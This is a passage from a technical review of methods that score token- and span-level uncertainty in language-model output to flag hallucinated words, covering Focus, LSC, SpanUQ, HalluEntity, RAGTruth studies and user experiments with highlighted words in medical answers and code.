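Neither CCP nor SAR can detect uncertainty that an earlier word has already resolved. At the second "Oxford", CCP has no alternative token to count and SAR has no surprisal to weight. Focus, a method that Tianhang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this problem.

Focus makes three changes to the usual token scores. It scores only keywords, such as names and other nouns, because function words rarely carry a factual error. It corrects for word frequency, since a rare word can have a low probability just because the model seldom sees it. And it raises a keyword's score if the model paid attention to doubtful keywords while processing it. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and it assigns each of them a weight. In simplified form, the last step is:

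$$s_t = u_t + \gamma \sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\, s_j$$

Here $u_t$ is the keyword's own uncertainty, $a_{tj}$ is the attention it gives to an earlier keyword $j$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the uncertainty passed on from earlier keywords. Suppose the first "Oxford" has a score of 1 bit, the second's own uncertainty is close to zero, the attention weight between them is 0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The second "Oxford" then gets a score of about 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 bits, and a tool with a threshold of 0.5 bits would mark both.

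This counts the choice of city twice, unlike the chain rule, but it suits a reader who wants to know where the man lives. If we average over both cities the model could have written first, the second name has a 0.5 probability of being "Oxford" and an entropy of one bit. Resampling the whole sentence would show this uncertainty. Focus uses attention as a substitute for resampling, so it needs only one response.

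Attention doesn't always show which words depend on which. In "He studied at Oxford, a city in England", the model may attend strongly to "Oxford" when it writes "England". Focus would then add some of the uncertainty about "Oxford" to the score for "England", although Oxford is in England wherever the man studied. Over a long text, this added uncertainty can spread to many correct words that mention the same person or place.

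Focus can also miss uncertainty at tokens that are not keywords. In the electricity problem that Bigelow and colleagues resampled, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Neither is a keyword, so Focus would have no score to pass on from there. The method also requires attention weights, which commercial interfaces do not provide, but an open model can be used to score a closed model's text. Tianhang Zhang and colleagues used open LLaMA models to score text that GPT-3 had written. The scores then reflect the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the text. *HalluEntity*, a data set that labels individual entities, has since made it possible to compare such scores directly.

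### Looking for a pair of uncertain words

Some interfaces return the probability of the written token but no alternatives, as a forum user found with GPT-5.2. CCP needs those alternatives, so it can't be used there. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LSC, that works without them. It scores a response by its least certain pair of neighbouring words.

LSC first averages the probabilities of the tokens in each word, which gives the word's confidence $q_k$. It then averages every two neighbouring words and keeps the lowest result:

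$$C = \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

The response's risk is the negative logarithm of $C$. Qiao and colleagues chose pairs as a compromise between averaging over the whole response, which can hide a short error, and using the least probable single token, which is often just a rare name or an unusual piece of a word.

Averaging makes one-word errors harder for LSC to find. Suppose a text contains "born in 1941 in a quiet valley", where both instances of "in" have a confidence of 0.98, "1941" has 0.30, "quiet" 0.40 and "valley" 0.50. The pair "in 1941" averages 0.64 and "quiet valley" averages 0.45, so LSC selects "quiet valley". Even if "1941" had a probability of zero, its pair would average 0.49. Years, numbers and short names often stand between high-confidence words, so LSC can miss the words a reader would want to check.

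An experiment in the paper confirms that LSC gives more weight to longer stretches of doubt. Qiao and colleagues artificially lowered the confidence of either one word or two neighbouring words, keeping the total reduction in log confidence the same. The risk rose more than three times as much when they changed two words.

In the main tests, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four data sets, and an answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to a reference. LSC had an average AUROC of 0.80 across the 16 combinations of model and data set, compared with 0.75 for the least probable token and 0.61 for the average token entropy of the response.

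But more than 80% of the gap between LSC and token entropy comes from two of the data sets, whose questions are about a passage or a conversation. On trivia questions, token entropy averaged 0.82 and LSC 0.84, and on questions from Google searches they averaged 0.72 and 0.80. On the passage and conversation questions, token entropy scored 0.29 to 0.35 for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, far below what guessing would score, so wrong answers had *lower* average entropy than right ones.

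Answer length may explain this strange result. The references are short, so a long answer can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. A long answer also tends to have a low average entropy, because it includes many predictable words, and a low minimum, because the minimum is taken over more pairs. A score based on the minimum would then seem to detect errors partly because it detects length.

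LSC's results are much weaker with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages, its AUROC was 0.59. On FELM, which covers five fields including science and mathematics, its AUROC was 0.60. Two scores that use the full next-token distribution, one of them the average token entropy, did better on FELM, at 0.63 and 0.65. On the 411 RAGTruth responses with an unsupported passage, LSC's average precision in finding the marked tokens was 17%, the highest of the methods Qiao and colleagues compared.

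### Training a probe to find doubtful spans

All four methods so far start from token probabilities, which the model computes from its hidden states. The hidden states therefore contain at least as much information about the model's uncertainty as the probabilities do. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question that a small Qwen model answered wrongly in every sample. The entropy over answers was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it shows why researchers train probes to detect uncertainty from hidden states.

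Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe that finds spans and scores their uncertainty. Their example is the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. The probe is designed to return "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901", each with its own uncertainty. A single score for the whole sentence would mix the correct facts with the wrong year, while token-level scoring would also rate words like "was" and "a".

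The probe has about 25 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. For Qwen3-14B, it averages the hidden states from layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40, where the researchers found the strongest signal. It has 32 slots, an idea borrowed from software that finds objects in images. Each slot predicts where a span begins and ends, whether the span is real, and how uncertain it is. The spans can overlap. The probe makes a run through the language model less than 3% longer, whereas resampling takes 10 to 20 times as long as the probe.

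To train it, Zhang and colleagues needed a label for every span:

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding and 20 more by sampling at a temperature of 1.
2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, splits the greedy response into claims and records which words express each one.
3. The same judge decides for each claim and each of the 20 samples whether the sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
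4. The label is the number of contradictions divided by the number of contradictions and supports together.

If 13 samples contradict "1901", 3 support it and 4 give no year, the label is 13/16 = 0.81. The calculation uses no reference text, so the probe learns to predict how much the model's own answers disagree, not whether the claim is true.

Leaving out the samples that do not mention a claim can make an invented detail look well supported. Suppose the greedy response invents an award, one sample repeats it and the other 19 do not mention it. No sample contradicts the claim, so its label is zero, the same as for a fact that all 20 samples support. If no sample mentions the award, the claim is dropped from the data. Yet details that appear in only one or two of the 21 responses are often the ones a reader should check.

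The resulting benchmark has 20,000 prompts and about 293,000 spans. The prompts include questions typed into Google, trivia, requests for explanations, biographies, and difficult questions from collections designed to provoke errors. About 62% of the spans have labels below 0.1, and 18% have labels above 0.9.

The table shows how well four methods predict whether a span's label is at least 0.5. Token entropy is averaged over the tokens in the span. The simple probe is a small network that reads the same hidden states but receives the correct span boundaries. SelfCheckGPT compares the response with ten samples and gives every span in it the same score.

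| Model | Token entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Simple probe | SpanUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 | 0.808 | 0.881 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.580 | 0.801 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.873 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.592 | 0.813 | 0.893 | 0.936 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.569 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.908 |

Most of the improvement over token entropy comes from using the hidden states, since even the simple probe reaches 0.86 to 0.89. SpanUQ's range of 0.908 to 0.944 comes from one training run per model. Its average over five runs that differ only in their random starting point ranges from 0.884 to 0.930, which is still far above token entropy.

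Averaging over a span may make token entropy do somewhat worse here than it has to, because it dilutes one uncertain digit with its certain neighbours. Fadeeva and colleagues found that taking the maximum worked noticeably better. But averaging alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. The gap probably also arises partly because the model had already resolved some of its uncertainty at an earlier word.

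SpanUQ also found the spans well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.91. Fixed windows of 20 tokens reached 0.65, and a method that builds spans by applying a threshold to token scores reached 0.39. However, the criterion was lenient, because a predicted span counted as correct if its overlap with the true span was at least 30% of their combined length. A match could therefore include several extra words.

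The AUROCs above measure how well the probe predicts the kind of label it was trained on. For an independent test, five annotators checked 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B against outside sources and found 18.6% false. For each method, Zhang and colleagues then removed the 20% of spans it rated most uncertain and measured the error rate in the rest.

| Method | False spans among the remaining 80% | Share of all false spans removed |
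|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 16.1% | 31% |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 35% |
| Simple probe | 12.8% | 45% |
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 55% |

The last column is calculated from the error rates. If a tool underlined the 400 spans that SpanUQ rated most uncertain, about 204 of them would be false, compared with about 129 for token entropy and 74 for a random choice. SpanUQ is clearly the best, but its lead is smaller than you would expect from the AUROCs. Token entropy does better than SelfCheckGPT here, although SelfCheckGPT was 20 points ahead on the other test. So a method that is better at predicting disagreement between samples is not necessarily better at finding false statements.

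The labels miss some of the errors that the human annotators found. Of the spans with a label below 0.5, meaning that most of the samples that took a position supported them, 8.6% were false. These false spans, about 147 of them, make up roughly 40% of all the errors. A quarter of the errors had a label below 0.2. Of the spans with a label of at least 0.5, 22% were true. The researchers checked 45 of these and found that the samples did disagree in 40 cases, so the model was unsure of something it had got right.

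A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore rate many false spans as fairly certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may contain uncertainty that never appears in the samples, but training does not reward the probe for detecting it. They advise developers to tell readers that unmarked text has not been checked.

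## Tests on labelled text and with readers

To test whether a score marks the words that are wrong, researchers need text with labelled errors. They can then count how many of the errors the score marks and how many correct words it also marks. Other researchers have shown people the marks and measured whether their decisions improved.

### Biographies with labelled errors

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a data set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with the errors labelled. It builds on data from FactScore, which already listed the factual statements in each biography and whether the person's Wikipedia page supported them. GPT-4o divided the text into short units and used the statements to label each unit true or false. The researchers then checked the labels by hand.

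One biography states that Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949. Wikipedia supports the nationality but not the date, so "American" counts as true and "December 18, 1949" as false. Words such as "is" and "an" always count as true. The paper calls each labelled word or phrase an entity, although many are not names. The biographies contain 18,785 entities, about 120 each, and 15% are false.

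GPT-4o's labels rarely needed correction. *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 between GPT-4o's labels and the hand-checked ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The original list of statements is less reliable, because a true statement counts as false if the Wikipedia page doesn't support it. The researchers fixed some of these errors by searching Google wherever GPT-4o disagreed with the list.

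Other labelling errors may remain. One biography says that the footballer Fernandinho moved to the Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005, and the paper treats "Ukrainian club" as hallucinated. The best-known footballer of that name did make that move, so the label may come from a page about a different Fernandinho.

### Precision when errors are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so Yeh and colleagues also calculated the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked units that are false, and recall is the share of false units that are marked. A low threshold gives high recall but usually low precision, and the curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

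Suppose a score ranks five words, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, right, wrong, right. Marking only the first word finds one of the two errors, with a precision of 1. Finding the other error means marking the first four words, two of which are wrong, so the precision is 0.5. The average of the two precisions is 0.75.

Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the share of errors. If a tool marks HalluEntity units at random, about 15% of the units it marks will be false, however many it marks, so the chance level for AUPRC on this dataset is 0.15. The chance level for AUROC is always 0.5.

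The table compares five scores, all calculated with Llama3-8B and averaged over the tokens in each unit. Precision and recall are for the threshold that gives the best F1 score. The last two columns convert them into numbers of marks for an average biography of 120 units, 18 of them false.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Units marked | False units marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
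| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 74 | 13 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 93 | 15 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 120 | 18 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 35 | 9 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 31 | 12 |

Token entropy is only slightly better than chance on both measures. At its best threshold, a tool would mark more than three-quarters of the biography, and 78 of its 93 marks would be on correct units. The F1 score at that threshold is 0.28, compared with 0.26 for marking every unit. This comparison slightly favours entropy, because the researchers needed the labels to choose the threshold.

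CCP has a clearly higher AUPRC than entropy, even though its best threshold marks everything. Its highest scores must therefore fall on false units more often than entropy's do, so CCP would suit a tool that marks only a few words, if missing most errors is acceptable.

Focus is the best of the five, although 19 of its 31 marks are on correct units. Its lead probably overstates how well it estimates uncertainty, because it gives function words a score of zero, and function words nearly always count as true in this data set. Focus therefore gains by ranking "is" and "an" below every name. A developer could apply the same filter to token entropy, but Yeh and colleagues do not report that combination, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the filter and how much from Focus's other changes.

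The choice of scoring model mattered much less than the choice of score. Across 17 models with at least 2.7 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.66 for token entropy and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models were seldom better. For token entropy, Llama3-70B had almost the same AUROC as Llama3-8B, and the smallest of the 17, Microsoft's phi-2, had the best result. The clearest exception was Gemma 2 with Focus, where AUPRC rose from 0.28 with 9 billion parameters to 0.40 with 27 billion.

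All five scores did badly on the 54 biographies in which fewer than 10% of the units were false, with an F1 of around 0.2. This is a practical problem because better models make fewer errors, which makes the errors harder to mark accurately.

### Numbers, names and the ends of sentences

Numbers had the highest error rate of the word types that Yeh and colleagues report. About 36% of numbers belonged to false units, compared with 34% of common nouns, 31% of proper nouns, 29% of adjectives and 12% of prepositions. Most of these rates are above 15% because they count single words, and false units such as dates and places tend to be longer than units such as "is".

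Digits had the lowest entropy of any token type in the worked solutions that Zhou and colleagues studied. They may well have higher entropy in a biography, and a low average for numbers in one kind of text doesn't mean that numbers are reliable in another. The error rate for people's names was 13%, unusually low for names, probably because the prompt already contained the person's name.

The error rate also rose over the course of a sentence, from 9% for the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% for the last six. Uncertainty, however, tends to fall. Xu and colleagues found that entropy was highest at the start of a sentence, and Yeh and colleagues found that flagging errors by surprisal gave many false alarms there and missed more errors towards the end.

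Sentences in biographies often open with a safe phrase, such as "He began his career", and end with the details, where the earlier words have already narrowed the choice. Focus, which uses attention to pass uncertainty from earlier words to later ones, missed fewer errors at the ends of sentences than at the start. However, it also flagged more correct words as errors there, so attention seems to pass uncertainty to some words that are correct.

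Correct names often have high scores too. The biography of the actress Taral Hicks says she appeared in films such as *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. The titles are correct, but the model could have listed them in any order. If it knows exactly these three films and every order is equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits at the first title, 1 bit at the second and zero at the third. A threshold of 0.9 bits would mark the first two, although the model has no doubt about any of the films.

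SAR avoids many of these false alarms but misses more errors, partly because it handles repetition poorly. In one biography, it gives a low score to the second mention of "Santa Cruz".

### When another model wrote the text

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but Yeh and colleagues had no access to its next-token distributions. They instead ran the text through the 17 models and calculated each model's entropy at every position. The results therefore show how uncertain Llama or Qwen would be at each point in the text. ChatGPT may have been more or less uncertain at the same points. For example, it may have been certain of a birth date that Llama had never encountered.

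Yeh and colleagues defend the substitution with a second experiment, in which three open models wrote biographies. They calculated entropies for each text using both the model that wrote it and other models. The correlations between the original model's entropies and a substitute's ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, and they conclude that a substitute closely reproduces the original model's entropies.

The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. Much of the agreement may come from features of language that all models learn, such as the wide choice of words at the start of a sentence and the near-certainty of word endings. Two models can have similar entropy in these places and still differ on which birth dates are doubtful. Such differences would hardly lower the correlation, because facts make up a small part of a text, but finding errors depends on them. Phi-2 had the lowest correlation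 with all three authors, yet its entropy was the best at finding ChatGPT's errors.

There is some evidence that entropy works better when it comes from the model that wrote the text. In SpanUQ's test, Qwen3-14B's entropy on its own text was clearly better than chance at finding false spans. But that test used different text and scored only spans with factual content, so the two results are not directly comparable.

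### The first wrong token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, calculated entropy with the same models that wrote the text. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise articles and describe data from a supplied source. Annotators marked the passages that the source contradicts or does not support. Three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 6,857 of these passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

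Snel and Oh compared the tokens at each position in the marked passages (first, second and so on) with tokens outside the passages. The AUROC of entropy was close to 0.8 for the first token in all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. A tool that marks single tokens may therefore flag the start of an error and leave the rest unmarked, as in the example of the man who studied at Oxford.

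The result for the first token is encouraging, but the comparison makes the task fairly easy. Most tokens outside the passages are word endings, function words and the later parts of names, which usually have low entropy. The first token of a date would probably have higher entropy than these whether the date was right or wrong. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of wrong details with the first tokens of correct ones. Snel and Oh compared their passages with ordinary text at matching positions, but they counted those positions from near the start of the text, not from the start of a detail. They also found that detection of the first token varied heavily between responses.

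### Entropy as one signal among many

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a detector, trained on RAGTruth, that combines 33 measurements for every word. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word also appears in the source. Seven come from an entailment model that compares each sentence with the source. The other six, including entropy, come from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Six other models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses, so the entropy is again the uncertainty of a model that didn't write the text.

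A small neural network that processed the 33 measurements in both directions reached an AUROC of 0.840. A simpler classifier that used the same measurements but classified each word separately reached 0.730. Entropy alone reached 0.551. Its average precision was 0.047, no better than the score of about 0.056 expected from random marking if 5.6% of the test words were hallucinated, as in the data set overall.

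The paper does not isolate how much entropy adds to the other measurements, but it can't be much. The network reached an AUROC of 0.832 in one run with the text measurements alone, and 0.845 when both the entailment model and TinyLlama were added. That gain of 0.013 comes from thirteen measurements combined, including entropy.

Itkin attributes entropy's poor result to the use of an outside model. Snel and Oh's figures suggest another explanation, that entropy mainly detects the first word of a hallucinated passage. Hallucinated passages in RAGTruth have a mean length of 9.4 words, so only about 11% of hallucinated words come first. If the AUROC is 0.80 for first words and 0.52 for the rest, the overall AUROC is 0.55, almost exactly what Itkin measured. Using the entropy of the models that wrote the text might therefore make little difference to detecting whole passages.

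Word order helps the network detect hallucinated words because they come in runs. After a hallucinated word, the next is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct word, so the network can use evidence about one word to judge its neighbours. When Itkin trained and tested the network on shuffled words, its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.791.

#### What the rise at the start of a passage means

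TinyLlama's average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of 1,136 hallucinated passages of at least three words. The paper gives no unit, but it uses natural logarithms elsewhere. If it does so here, the rise is from 1.70 to 2.39 bits. In either unit, the average was above 1 bit before the passages began, so a tool with a 1-bit threshold would often mark the correct words just before them.

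The rise has the same weakness as Snel and Oh's comparison. Hallucinated passages often begin where a response introduces a name or a number, and entropy may rise at correct names and numbers as well. Itkin does not report how entropy changes at the start of correct details.

Another of Itkin's analyses controls for topic by comparing two responses to the same prompt, one with a hallucination and one without. The entropy difference was 0.295 when different models had written the two responses, and 0.090, about 70% smaller, when the same model had written both. A model that makes more mistakes may also write in a style that TinyLlama predicts less accurately, in which case entropy would partly reflect which model wrote the text. HalluEntity does not have this problem, because ChatGPT wrote all of its biographies. Itkin's same-model comparison covers 7,492 words from 69 prompts, and the paper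 gives no significance test for the 0.090 difference.

Even a real rise in entropy at the start of a hallucinated passage is hard to use, because so few words are hallucinated. In RAGTruth, about 56 of every 1,000 words are hallucinated, and six of those are the first word of their passage. A threshold that marked 80% of these first words and 20% of all other words would mark about five first words, ten later words in hallucinated passages and 189 correct words. Only 7% of the marked words would be hallucinated, compared with 5.6% if words were marked at random.

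#### Hidden states on the same text

Hidden states worked very well for SpanUQ but poorly in Itkin's tests. Itkin trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to find hallucinated words in the models' own responses. The probes' AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.57, and a network that processed the hidden states in sequence reached about 0.63.

Part of the gap may arise because SpanUQ's probe mainly learned to predict whether a model's answers disagree, while RAGTruth's labels depend on what the source supports. The probes may also have been weaker than necessary, since Itkin's own overview lists another method that uses a model's internal activations and reaches 0.836 on RAGTruth.

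### What readers do with marked words

Marks that are mostly in the wrong places may still help readers by making them slow down and check more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people in the United States. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, all had used language models before, and none worked in medicine.

Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with yes or no. For every question they saw a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the eight responses were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the response or search Google before answering. The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

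- no information about uncertainty;
- one uncertainty score for the whole response;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- a red background behind individual words, darker for more uncertain ones.

The word scores were based on token probabilities, not entropy. For a single-token word, the score was 1 minus the token's probability, and for words with several tokens the researchers first averaged the tokens' log probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.3 therefore had an uncertainty of 70%, even if all the alternatives were synonyms. Participants could point at a word to see its exact score, and could set a threshold so that only words above it stood out.

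The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model, how often they were right, and how confident they were in their own answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole response | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
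| Arguments | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw marked words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, a statistically significant difference. Agreement was about six percentage points higher both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Half of the responses were wrong, so the two effects on accuracy cancelled out.

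Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking individual words reassures people. Readers may have assumed the unmarked words were right, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly. The increase in agreement was also modest, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

Marking words did not significantly change how often people checked the response. Some participants said the marks guided their attention, and one wanted to double-check when many words were red. Others found them distracting or called them "visual noise".

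The diagram of arguments had a stronger effect on checking. People who saw it checked less, even though they were less confident in their own answers. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty, and clicked links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper separately reports rates of 11.8% for right responses and 20.4% for wrong ones, which cannot average to 31.8%.

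The experiment does not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty per word. The word scores came from token probabilities, while for the other two displays the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty. The displays also looked different and gave people different things to do. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design to match how systems measure uncertainty at each level. They did not select the responses for accurate uncertainty scores, so better-placed marks might have helped more.

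### Highlights in code

In an earlier experiment, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. For each task, they had to correct faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. They worked with no highlights, with highlights on the tokens that Codex had given the lowest probabilities, or with highlights on the tokens that a programmer would be most likely to edit. The highlights based on likely edits were much more likely to be on code that needed changing than those based on token probability.

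The researchers first asked nine other people to correct the same code, to find out which tokens programmers edit. Six people worked on each task. If three of them changed, deleted or commented out a token, its edit probability was 0.5.

Highlights based on edits helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes. Programmers were more likely to edit the highlighted tokens, and they rated these highlights as more useful than ones based on token probability. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit over plain code on several measures. With only 30 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight benefit, but the edit-based highlights clearly worked better.

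In one of the paper's examples, the code contains "1" where it should have "-1". The edit-based highlight falls on that part, but the probability-based highlight falls on the function's name. The name is largely a free choice, so highlighting by token entropy would mark it too.

An unusual name can still be a real error. In one task, Codex named its function "is_ugly" when the task required "isUgly". Highlighting the name would have been useful, but the programmer would have needed to know the required name to see why.

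The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, an advantage that a working tool would not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that developers could train a more general version on the programmers' edits that coding tools record. Participants preferred shading to exact probabilities, and asked for control over the threshold and an explanation of why code was uncertain.
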